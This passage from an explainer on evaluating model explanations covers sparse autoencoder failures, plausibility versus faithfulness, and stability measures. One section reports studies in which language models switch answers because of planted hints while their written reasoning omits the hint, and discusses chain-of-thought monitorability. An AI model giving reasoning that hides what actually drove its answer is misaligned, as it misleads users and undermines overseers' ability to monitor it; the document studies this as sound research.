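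A sparsity penalty can cause a problem called feature absorption. Suppose a language model represents "mammal" as one direction in its activity and "pig" as another, so that the word "pig" produces the sum of the two. An autoencoder with one feature for each concept needs two active features for "pig". It can use only one, and still reconstruct the activity perfectly, if its "pig" feature points along the sum and its "mammal" feature stays off. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the sparsity penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for nested features like these, absorption keeps reconstruction perfect and lowers the sparsity loss, so training encourages it. The feature labelled "mammal" now means "mammal, except pigs", so someone who sees it inactive on "pig" could wrongly conclude that the model does not represent pigs as mammals.

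A second failure occurs when researchers allow too few active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, created artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder trained with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 correctly. One trained with an L0 of 5 mixed features that tended to occur together, which affected every feature it learned. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, while an autoencoder built from the true features with the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The usual comparison of reconstruction error at equal L0 would therefore favour the wrong autoencoder.

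This happens because a feature that blends several concepts covers more of the input when only a few features may be active. In a smaller test with five features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the correct answer and set L0 at 1.8 when the true value was 2. Training moved away from the correct answer, and they prove that this pressure exists whenever L0 is too low. In real language models, nobody knows the true L0. For the models they tested, accuracy at identifying known concepts peaked at an L0 of around 200, while many publicly available autoencoders have values below 100. This suggests that many of those autoencoders are too sparse, although the evidence from real models is less direct than that from artificial data.

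*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard plot with other tests on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. At low L0, a design called Matryoshka, which learns features at several levels of generality, came fifth of the seven on reconstruction. It still did best on five of the benchmark's eight measures, including absorption and a test of whether editing features can change one fact (the country Paris is in) without changing another (the language people speak there). Sparser autoencoders often had features that were easier to describe, while less sparse ones reconstructed better and showed less absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

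Some of the benchmark's tests have since turned out to be unreliable. Chanin (2026) audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends abandoning two, both of which had favoured Matryoshka. One measures whether deleting a few features removes an unwanted association, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. On artificial data, a perfect autoencoder scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained ones. The other measures whether deleting the features for one class leaves other classes alone. At its standard setting, its scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely the learned features matched the true ones.

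That weakens the case for Matryoshka, which now rests on three tests instead of five, but it does not justify relying on the standard plot. Chanin found that reconstruction error distinguished between autoencoders more precisely than any of the audited tests, but in *Sparse but Wrong* the same measure favoured the wrong features. Chanin is an author of all four works on autoencoders discussed here, so confirmation from other groups would be valuable.

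### Counting bits instead of features

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct every input with only one active feature, by having a separate feature for each input. It would be as sparse as possible by L0 but would explain nothing. Description length avoids this problem by counting everything needed to recover the original: the explanation, the vocabulary it uses and the corrections for its errors.

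In the loan example, each condition in a rule takes 3 bits, 2 to identify one of four factors and 1 to record whether it is present or absent. Each exception takes 4 bits to identify one of 16 possible applicants. The table leaves out the few bits needed to mark where each list ends.

| Rules | Bits for rules | Bits for exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 12 |
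| Refuse if H and U | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 10 |
| Refuse if H, U and D; refuse if H, U and I | 6 × 3 = 18 | 0 | 18 |

"Approve everyone" is short, but it no longer has the lowest total because its three exceptions now count. "Refuse if H and U" has the lowest total, with one exception, an applicant who has neither delinquency nor inquiries. A lender who published the rule without the exception would mislead only that applicant. The totals also depend on the language in which the rules are written. If a rule could contain "D or I", the exact version would need only four conditions, or 12 bits plus the bits needed to encode the "or". Anyone comparing explanations this way should therefore choose the language first.

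*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies description length to sparse autoencoders, which it can rank differently from L0. Suppose a model represents objects with 16 possible colours, 16 shapes and 16 positions. One autoencoder has a feature for each colour, shape and position, which makes 48 features with 3 active at a time. Another has a feature for each combination, which makes 4,096 features with 1 active at a time. The second is three times as sparse by L0. But describing an object takes 12 bits with either autoencoder, because picking one feature out of 4,096 takes as many bits as picking one out of 16 three times. If each feature takes 100 bits to define, the first autoencoder's dictionary takes 4,800 bits and the second's takes 409,600.

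Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the method requires all the autoencoders being compared to have nearly equal reconstruction error, and that changing the number of active features usually changes that error. They conclude that researchers cannot use the method to choose L0 for an autoencoder of a given size.

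## Measuring agreement with human intuition

A sparse explanation can still include reasons that no expert would accept. Measures of plausibility check for this. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications and sorted the computed measures it found into 41 groups. Twelve groups relate to plausibility, and almost none of those involve changing the model or its input to see what happens, so a high score is little evidence that the model used the stated reasons.

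### Overlap, choices and ratings

One approach is to have people mark the evidence in advance. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembles seven collections of text tasks in which annotators had marked the passages that support the right answer. In a film review labelled positive, for example, they marked the phrases that show the reviewer's approval.

ERASER compares a model's rationale with these markings in two main ways. The first, intersection over union, divides the number of words that both include by the number that at least one includes. ERASER counts a passage as a match if this ratio exceeds 0.5. The second computes precision, recall and F1 over individual words. Precision is the share of the rationale's words that people also marked, recall is the share of the marked words that the rationale includes, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).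 For attributions, which score every word, ERASER ranks the words by score and measures precision and recall at each possible cut-off.

The loan model shows what such a score can miss. Suppose a credit expert marks delinquency, utilisation and inquiries as good reasons for refusal and a short credit history as a poor one. The table compares two possible denial notices with the expert's markings.

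| Reasons on the notice | Intersection over union | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Short history and high utilisation | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The first notice scores twice as high on F1, although it leaves out the two factors that would each have changed the decision. The expert marked the factors that matter when judging borrowers, so a notice scores lower if it also reports other factors that this model relies on.

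The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. In *Why do you think that?* (2020), a method that selects words from film reviews as rationales scored 1.2 out of 100 on an F1 based on matched passages and 32.2 on the word-by-word F1. Training the method on human markings raised the first score to 12.4 and lowered the second to 28.5. The two measures can disagree because scattered words can include much of what people marked without covering half of any one phrase.

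People also disagree with each other. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority, the average F1 was 0.80 for film reviews but only 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. A method that scores 0.62 on the Wikipedia questions agrees with the majority about as well as one person does, so expecting a score of 1 makes little sense.

Forced choice needs no markings, because participants pick the best of two or more explanations. Pinto and Paquette consider this an approximate measure of plausibility, since people can pick the explanation that fits their intuitions without fully understanding it. Researchers can also ask people to rate each explanation, but the ratings depend on who they ask. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that technical vocabulary in a medical explanation may convince a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning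 is flawed. It also warns against using a single human answer to score explanations on subjective tasks such as identifying hate speech, where people can have different but equally valid reasons.

Readers also need to check what a paper means by "plausibility". *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) treats it as another name for how much users trust an explanation method. In work on counterfactuals, "plausible" often means that the altered input resembles real data.

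### Why plausibility cannot stand in for faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should evaluate plausibility and faithfulness separately, and that tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human markings do not solve this problem, because they record what a model should have used, and a model that gave a wrong answer may well have used something else.

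They extend the argument to how well people perform with an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its decision.

Some experiments with people can still test an explanation. In forward simulation, researchers compare each participant's prediction with the model's actual output, so the participant's opinion of the explanation doesn't count. A reader's approval doesn't meet the general requirement, stated in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a check must be able to refute the explanation.

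Plausibility and faithfulness can combine in four ways:

| Explanation | Example | What happens if the reader goes by plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | Delinquency adds 3 to the loan score | The reader accepts a true explanation |
| Faithful but implausible | A classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them | The reader rejects a true explanation and may miss a fault in the model |
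| Unfaithful but plausible | Claude says that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 | The reader accepts a false explanation |
| Unfaithful and implausible | The loan model refused the applicant for paying on time | The reader rejects a false explanation but may wrongly blame the model |

Ribeiro and colleagues made the wolf classifier faulty on purpose for an experiment. They trained it on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies, and chose the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

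The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that had most influenced the prediction. Afterwards, 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

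No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. Even so, the experiment shows how a useful explanation can get a low overlap score. Annotators asked to mark the parts of each photograph that show a wolf would have marked the animal, so an explanation that highlighted the snow would have scored close to zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues knew the model was at fault because they had built it to be flawed. Dembinsky and colleagues note that people normally cannot tell whether a strange explanation comes from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method. To find out, they would have to test the model, for instance by adding snow to a photograph of a husky.

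### Language models' accounts of their own answers

Language models are good at producing plausible explanations. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used test of whether such explanations are faithful. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model then switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its explanation mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) summarises both studies as showing that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it.

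Studies usually report a disclosure rate, the share of switched answers for which the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) measured it for three small models with three kinds of hint: attributing the answer to a Stanford professor, putting it in the question's metadata, and marking it with black squares. In every combination of model, task and hint, the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint for at least 80% of switched answers, and for metadata and black squares this was true of nearly all of them. A language model classified whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time.

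Disclosure rates from different studies are hard to compare because some studies use hints towards right answers and others use hints towards wrong ones. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, on questions that the model answers correctly without them, so that a changed answer is easier to attribute to the hint. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model could pick the hinted option by chance in a multiple-choice test.

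Zaman and Srivastava object that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When a model had not disclosed the hint, they replaced its reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so some of that reasoning did affect the outcome. They also generated many responses to each question. One model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for the other two kinds of hint.

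The objection is right that an omitted hint does not prove the rest of the reasoning false. But most users see one explanation, not sixteen, and in these cases it leaves out what changed the answer. The hint test rules out the claim that "these considerations explain why the model chose B and not its original answer", though the weaker claim that "these considerations affected the answer" might still hold.

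The test also becomes less informative as models improve, because better models are less likely to follow the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes this point and quotes the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Anthropic admits that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness. In November 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that no leading developer reported results from a comprehensive set of such tests.

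Another approach tests counterfactual simulatability, which is whether a model's stated reason predicts its answers to altered questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find.

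For each explanation, a language model wrote related questions, and people worked out what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. Precision is the share of those implied answers that the model gave. It was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. Chen and colleagues also measured plausibility, which they defined as people's preference for explanations that are factually correct and coherent, and found no correlation between plausibility and precision. Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make those explanations more precise. However, the annotators often disagreed about what an explanation implied, and this noise can hide a weak correlation, so the result is better evidence against a strong correlation than against a weak one.

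Precision also gives an explanation credit for answers that a reader could have predicted without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* corrects for this by comparing other models' predictions with and without the explanation, and dividing the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is the improvement divided by the original error rate, 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The gains for 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer produced gains that were lower by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. Both sets of explanations justified the same answers, so the difference suggests that a model's own explanation contains some information about that model beyond what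 any sensible justification would provide.

These are averages, and between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The principle sounds reasonable, and a reader couldn't tell from its wording that the model would abandon it. Gains were lowest on moral dilemmas like this one, at 6%, and highest on diabetes diagnosis, at 43%.

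People may benefit less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Some participants gave up a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that did not determine GPT-4's answer. The sample was small, and confidence may have risen partly because participants were seeing the questions a second time.

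Du and colleagues looked for the same gap within a single piece of reasoning. They cut a model's reasoning off after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and measured how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, two steps both began by raising the possibility of an error. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the original answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. The researchers then had other language models try to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Without special training, even the best model's score was one ninth of the highest that noise in the measurements allowed. How important a step sounds is therefore a poor guide to its effect, though the reasoning came from small models working on mathematics. A step can also be logically necessary without changing these odds, because the model would have produced it anyway.

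Planted hints and yes-or-no questions are artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 explained a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, its explanation wrongly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. A model used to investigate the behaviour produced the hypothesis that the names "max" and "min" caused the error, and renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. Karvonen and colleagues describe explanations found this way as often compelling but probably wrong or incomplete in many cases, so they score predictions only against the measured effects of such edits. In models that write out their reasoning, they found many behaviours whose causes were still hard to predict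 from that reasoning.

### Whether an explanation must be plausible to be understood

Pinto and Paquette hold that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible. The argument for this is that people use what they already know to fill in the missing steps of a short explanation. In their example, a student is said to be disengaged because of doing well on a problem. A teacher could understand every word of that and still not know how doing well leads to disengagement, or what to do about it.

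The wolf experiment counts against a strict version of the claim. Snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf, yet 25 of the 27 students understood that the classifier might be using it. Pinto and Paquette also say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model. That evidence is useful only if somebody can understand the explanation despite its implausibility.

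A weaker version is easier to defend. It requires only that readers can see how the stated reason could have produced the output. The students could see this because they knew classifiers pick up patterns in backgrounds. They considered snow an implausible reason for a person to give but a plausible one for a classifier trained on 20 photographs. Someone who knew nothing about machine learning might have found the same explanation baffling. A plausibility rating is therefore ambiguous unless the judges know whether they are rating a good reason for the answer or a likely reason for a model to have given it.

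Treating plausibility as a requirement also rewards explanations that confirm what the judge already believes. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that language models tend to agree with their users, which makes users more likely to accept their explanations, and cites studies in which people found explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that developers are especially prone to confirmation bias when they evaluate their own systems. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg describe plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation, not a property of the explanation, and conclude that pursuing it is an ethical issue. The problem is most serious when a model is faulty, because explanations chosen to match expectations tend to hide the fault.

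That is a good reason not to select explanations for plausibility, but intelligibility still matters. Evaluators can test intelligibility by asking readers to state what the explanation claims or predict what the model will do next, without asking whether they approve of the explanation.

### When a plausibility score is evidence, and how to report it

A plausibility score is valid evidence of how an audience sees an explanation. If a hospital wants to know whether doctors will dismiss an explanation as nonsense, it should ask doctors. Overlap with human markings is also useful when a system is meant to point readers to evidence. In a fact-checking tool, for example, readers can use a well-chosen sentence to check the answer, whether or not the model relied on that sentence.

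Judgements of plausibility can also help to evaluate a model once there is independent evidence that the explanation is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues showed LIME's explanations of their newsgroup classifier to people with no expertise in machine learning, who marked words that seemed irrelevant to religion. The researchers removed those words and retrained the classifier, which became more accurate on web pages from outside the original dataset. They used the participants' intuitions to judge the classifier rather than LIME's explanations. Researchers should not use plausibility to decide which explanation method is more faithful, because it is not evidence of faithfulness.

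Anyone reporting a plausibility score should name the measure and any threshold, and say who the judges were, what expertise they had and what question they answered. They should also report how much the judges agreed, since that shows what score is realistic. They should give separate results for correct and incorrect outputs, because plausibility will not help users catch mistakes if explanations of wrong answers score as high as explanations of right ones. They should also report the result of a faithfulness test alongside the plausibility score.

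For the first denial notice, such a report could read: "One credit expert, who had not seen the model, marked three of the four factors as good reasons for refusal. The two reasons on the notice have an F1 of 0.80 against the expert's three. We had no second expert, so we do not know how much experts agree. Removing either reason alone does not change the refusal."

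## Measuring stability

Two runs of an explanation method can give different reasons for the same refusal. A credit officer who saw both lists would need to know where the difference came from before relying on either. To measure stability, a tester can vary at least five things:

| What the tester varies | What a change in the explanation may mean |
|---|---|
| The input, slightly | The model behaves differently on the new input, or the method is erratic |
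| The method's random seed, the number that fixes its random choices | One run is not enough, or several answers fit about equally well |
| The reference input | The explanation now answers a different question |
| The trained model, by retraining on the same data | The data support more than one model |
| The explanation method | The methods measure different things, or at least one is inaccurate |

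Published definitions often leave this choice open. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes one that calls an explanation stable if it changes little when unimportant features vary slightly. But a tester who already knew which features were unimportant to the model would have less need for an explanation. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) instead defines stability as the chance that the model's prediction stays the same when one adds a few features to those in the explanation, which is closer to a test of faithfulness.

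### Small changes to the input

Let e(x) be the explanation of input x, let x′ be a nearby input, and let ‖a‖ be the length of a vector a. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz ratio, which is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

local Lipschitz ratio = max over x′ near x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

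This ratio can grow without limit if the explanation jumps. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, avoid the problem by dropping the denominator and fixing a radius r:

maximum sensitivity = max over x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖

Bhatt and colleagues compare only inputs for which the model gives the same output. Dai and colleagues average the change over noisy copies of the input instead of taking the maximum.

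Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that these measures ignore what the model does between x and x′. They propose three measures of relative stability, all of which compare only inputs in the same predicted class. Two of them are:

relative input stability = max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

relative output stability = max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε)

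Here h is the model's score, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and the divisions inside the bars are done feature by feature. The third measure divides by the change in the model's internal activity. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

To compute these for the loan model, suppose that D equals 1 when a payment is at least 30 days late, and that the applicant was exactly 30 days late. At 29 days the score would be 6.5 above the reference instead of 9.5, which is still a refusal, and the Shapley value of delinquency would fall from 3 to 0. That change in the explanation is correct. Now suppose that a noisy method lowers the value of delinquency from 3 to 2 at 31 days, although the score is the same as at 30. That change is an error. With lateness in days and ε = 0.001, the measures for each pair are:

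| Measure | 30 and 29 days (correct change) | 30 and 31 days (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sensitivity | 3 | 1 |
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 3 / 1 = 3 | 1 / 1 = 1 |
| Relative input stability | 1 / (1/30) = 30 | (1/3) / (1/30) = 10 |
| Relative output stability | 1 / 3 = 0.33 | (1/3) / 0.001 = 333 |

Three of the four measures give the correct change a worse value than the error. Only relative output stability gives the error the worse value, because it compares the change in the explanation with the change in the score. The Lipschitz ratio also depends on the units. If lateness is measured in 30-day months, the ratio for the correct change is 90.

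Explanations can change even when the model's output barely does. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) substantially changed explanations by altering images in ways that people could not see. In an example from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, a network classified two almost identical photographs as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the saliency maps, which highlight the most influential pixels, were very different. They searched for such worst cases with a limited number of tries, only 40 per input for LIME and SHAP, so the true maximum of the ratio may be higher than they estimated. They consider no single value of the ratio ideal and use it only to compare methods.

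Agarwal and colleagues compared seven explanation methods, including random scores as a control, on three datasets, including one of German credit applicants. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of many noisy copies of the input, was the most stable by the representation and output measures.

### A different random seed

The Shapley values for the loan model are exact because they average over all 24 orders of the factors. Twenty factors would have more than 10¹⁸ orders, so programs usually average over a random sample of them. In the loan model, H receives 4 in each order where U comes before it and 0 in the others. With a sample of ten orders, H's average therefore varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2/√10, or 0.63. In about 34% of such runs, either H or U scores above inquiries and takes a place on a two-reason notice. With 1,000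 orders, the standard deviation is 0.06, and H or U almost never outscores inquiries.

Sparse autoencoders can settle on different solutions each time they are trained, so using more samples does not make them stable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They paired each feature with its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder. They counted a pair as shared if the directions that detect the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions, and the directions that write the features back did too. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Each comparison used a single language model, so the differences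 come from the explanation method.

Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Some of these were easy to describe, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature would be active. A feature can therefore have a plausible and fairly accurate description and still not appear when an autoencoder is trained again.

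Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but their autoencoders were smaller, which tends to raise the figure, and they compared only one of the two directions. Removing the features that appeared in at least 95% of runs damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable features.

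The unstable features also covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run, although the individual features differed. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field using different axes, one with north and east and the other with northeast and northwest. A claim about the region may therefore hold across seeds even when a claim about one feature in it does not.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee stable features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of activity from Google's Gemma 2 2B model. One trained on 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) reconstructed the activity nearly as well as a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million, but only 29% of its features closely matched those of the reference. With 5 million tokens, only 2% did. Ghosh and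 colleagues recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever researchers treat individual features as scientific objects.

Better training can increase agreement between runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that this agreement should be a standard criterion, and reports an average similarity of about 0.80 for one common design. *Aligned Training* (2026) improves agreement by forcing each feature's two directions to match. But agreement is evidence of stability only if the runs are independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the company's public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They suspect this is why another team found such good matches between autoencoders in that collection.

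### A different reference applicant

If the reference applicant has high utilisation, the gap stays at 9.5 but the whole 4 goes to H, because U is already present whenever H is switched. A lender might reasonably choose such a reference if many approved customers have high utilisation.

The table compares this reference applicant with the original one and with a third, who has a short history and low utilisation.

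| Reference applicant | H | U | D | I | Top two reasons | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adverse factors | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | D and I | 1.37 |
| High utilisation only | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | H and D | 1.08 |
| Short history only | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | U and D | 1.08 |

The explanations in the second and third rows are simpler than the first when measured by entropy, but no more accurate, because each row correctly divides the gap between two particular people. The second row assigns zero to U, although removing U would lower the applicant's score by 4. Its top two reasons also match the credit expert's markings less well, with an F1 of 0.40 instead of 0.80.

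A lender could therefore control whether "short credit history" appears on the notice by choosing the reference. Bhatt and colleagues list several conventions, including an input for which the model's output is near zero and the average of the training data, but these can give different answers. Here the choice affects only the division between H and U. Their sum is 4 in all three rows, so "short history together with high utilisation adds 4" is a more stable claim than any claim about either one alone.

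### A retrained model

Suppose everyone with high utilisation in the lender's records also has a short history. Models with the terms 4·U and 4·H·U would then fit those records equally well. For the applicant with all four factors, the first model gives attributions of 0, 4, 3 and 2.5, and the second gives 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. Each set of attributions is accurate for its own model. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether a short history is connected with default, because the records give no basis for choosing between the two models.

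Bensmail (2025), in *EvoXplain*, looked for this effect by retraining neural networks many times, computing SHAP values for each one and checking whether the results formed separate clusters. They formed one cluster on a breast cancer dataset but several on a dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, although the networks trained on it were almost equally accurate. Logistic regression, a simple model that people can read directly, also produced different clusters on the cancer data, depending on how strongly training penalised large weights. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (2025) reports that explanations that score the words in a language model's input are similarly sensitive to the randomness of training.

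The explanation method also affects how much an explanation appears to change with training. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's explanations before and after fine-tuning, a second phase of training that adjusts more of the network. All three finished with an AUC above 0.99, where 1 means that a model separates the classes perfectly. To keep changes in accuracy from affecting the comparison, they used only the 2,430 images that every network classified correctly at both stages. For two explanation methods, the table gives the overlap between the areas highlighted before and after fine-tuning.

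| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network by one method and DenseNet201 by the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a claim about stability should name the method used, and that general claims need to be checked with several methods. They also point out that a developer could report only the more flattering result.

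The evidence supports that advice, but only the top two networks swap places, and ResNet50V2 comes last both times. The two methods are also closely related, so we can learn little from the comparison about methods such as LIME. Fine-tuning also changed the networks, so a faithful explanation may have had to change too, and a high overlap is not necessarily better.

### A different explanation method

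Disagreement between methods is common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan denial for which one explanation counted bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. Nearly all of them ignored differences in the raw numbers, because LIME and SHAP use different scales, and looked at the top features, their order and their signs. The simplest of the paper's six measures reflects this:

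feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Stricter versions also require a shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign or both.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in opposing orders for multiple defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95% of their top image regions, but two methods that score individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001. Random noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the researchers ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used very large samples.

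Some of these figures need to be compared with chance. Two lists of k features picked at random from d share a fraction k/d of their features on average. For top-five lists drawn from seven features, that average is 0.71, and the lowest possible agreement is 0.6. A top-five feature agreement of 0.7 on the reoffending data would therefore be no better than chance.

Methods can also disagree when all of them are right, because they measure different things. For the loan applicant, removing one factor at a time gives effects of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, and the top two factors are H and U. The top two by Shapley value are D and I. Feature agreement is therefore 0, although both lists are exact. In a second study, data scientists and researchers had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not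 know how to choose. It would be better to start by asking what each method measures.

Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence when the methods share assumptions. Krishna and colleagues found that certain pairs of gradient methods consistently agreed with each other on the reoffending data and disagreed with the rest, which suggests that the methods in each pair measure similar things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way for developers to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. If developers train for agreement, then agreement between those methods is partly a product of the training and no longer an independent check.

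### Whether a faithful explanation must be stable

An explanation can change after a small change to the input and still be faithful. The loan explanation that changes between 29 and 30 days is exactly right, because the model changes there too. Averaging the explanations for the two days would give delinquency 1.5 on both, which is more stable but wrong for each day. For small input changes, Pinto and Paquette therefore go too far when they argue that an explanation that is not adequately stable is unlikely to be faithful. Dai and colleagues' argument that differing explanations of similar inputs cannot all be correct holds only where the model treats those inputs alike.

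Stability is also easy to achieve without faithfulness. If the lender printed "delinquency and inquiries" on every notice, the maximum sensitivity would be 0, but the notice would be false for any applicant who had neither. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation is the best possible by their measure. Smoothing can create a milder version of this problem. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast SmoothGrad's explanations can change. The limit equals the model's steepest gradient divided by twice the amount of noise. It is rightly higher for a steeper model, but anyone can lower it by adding more noise.

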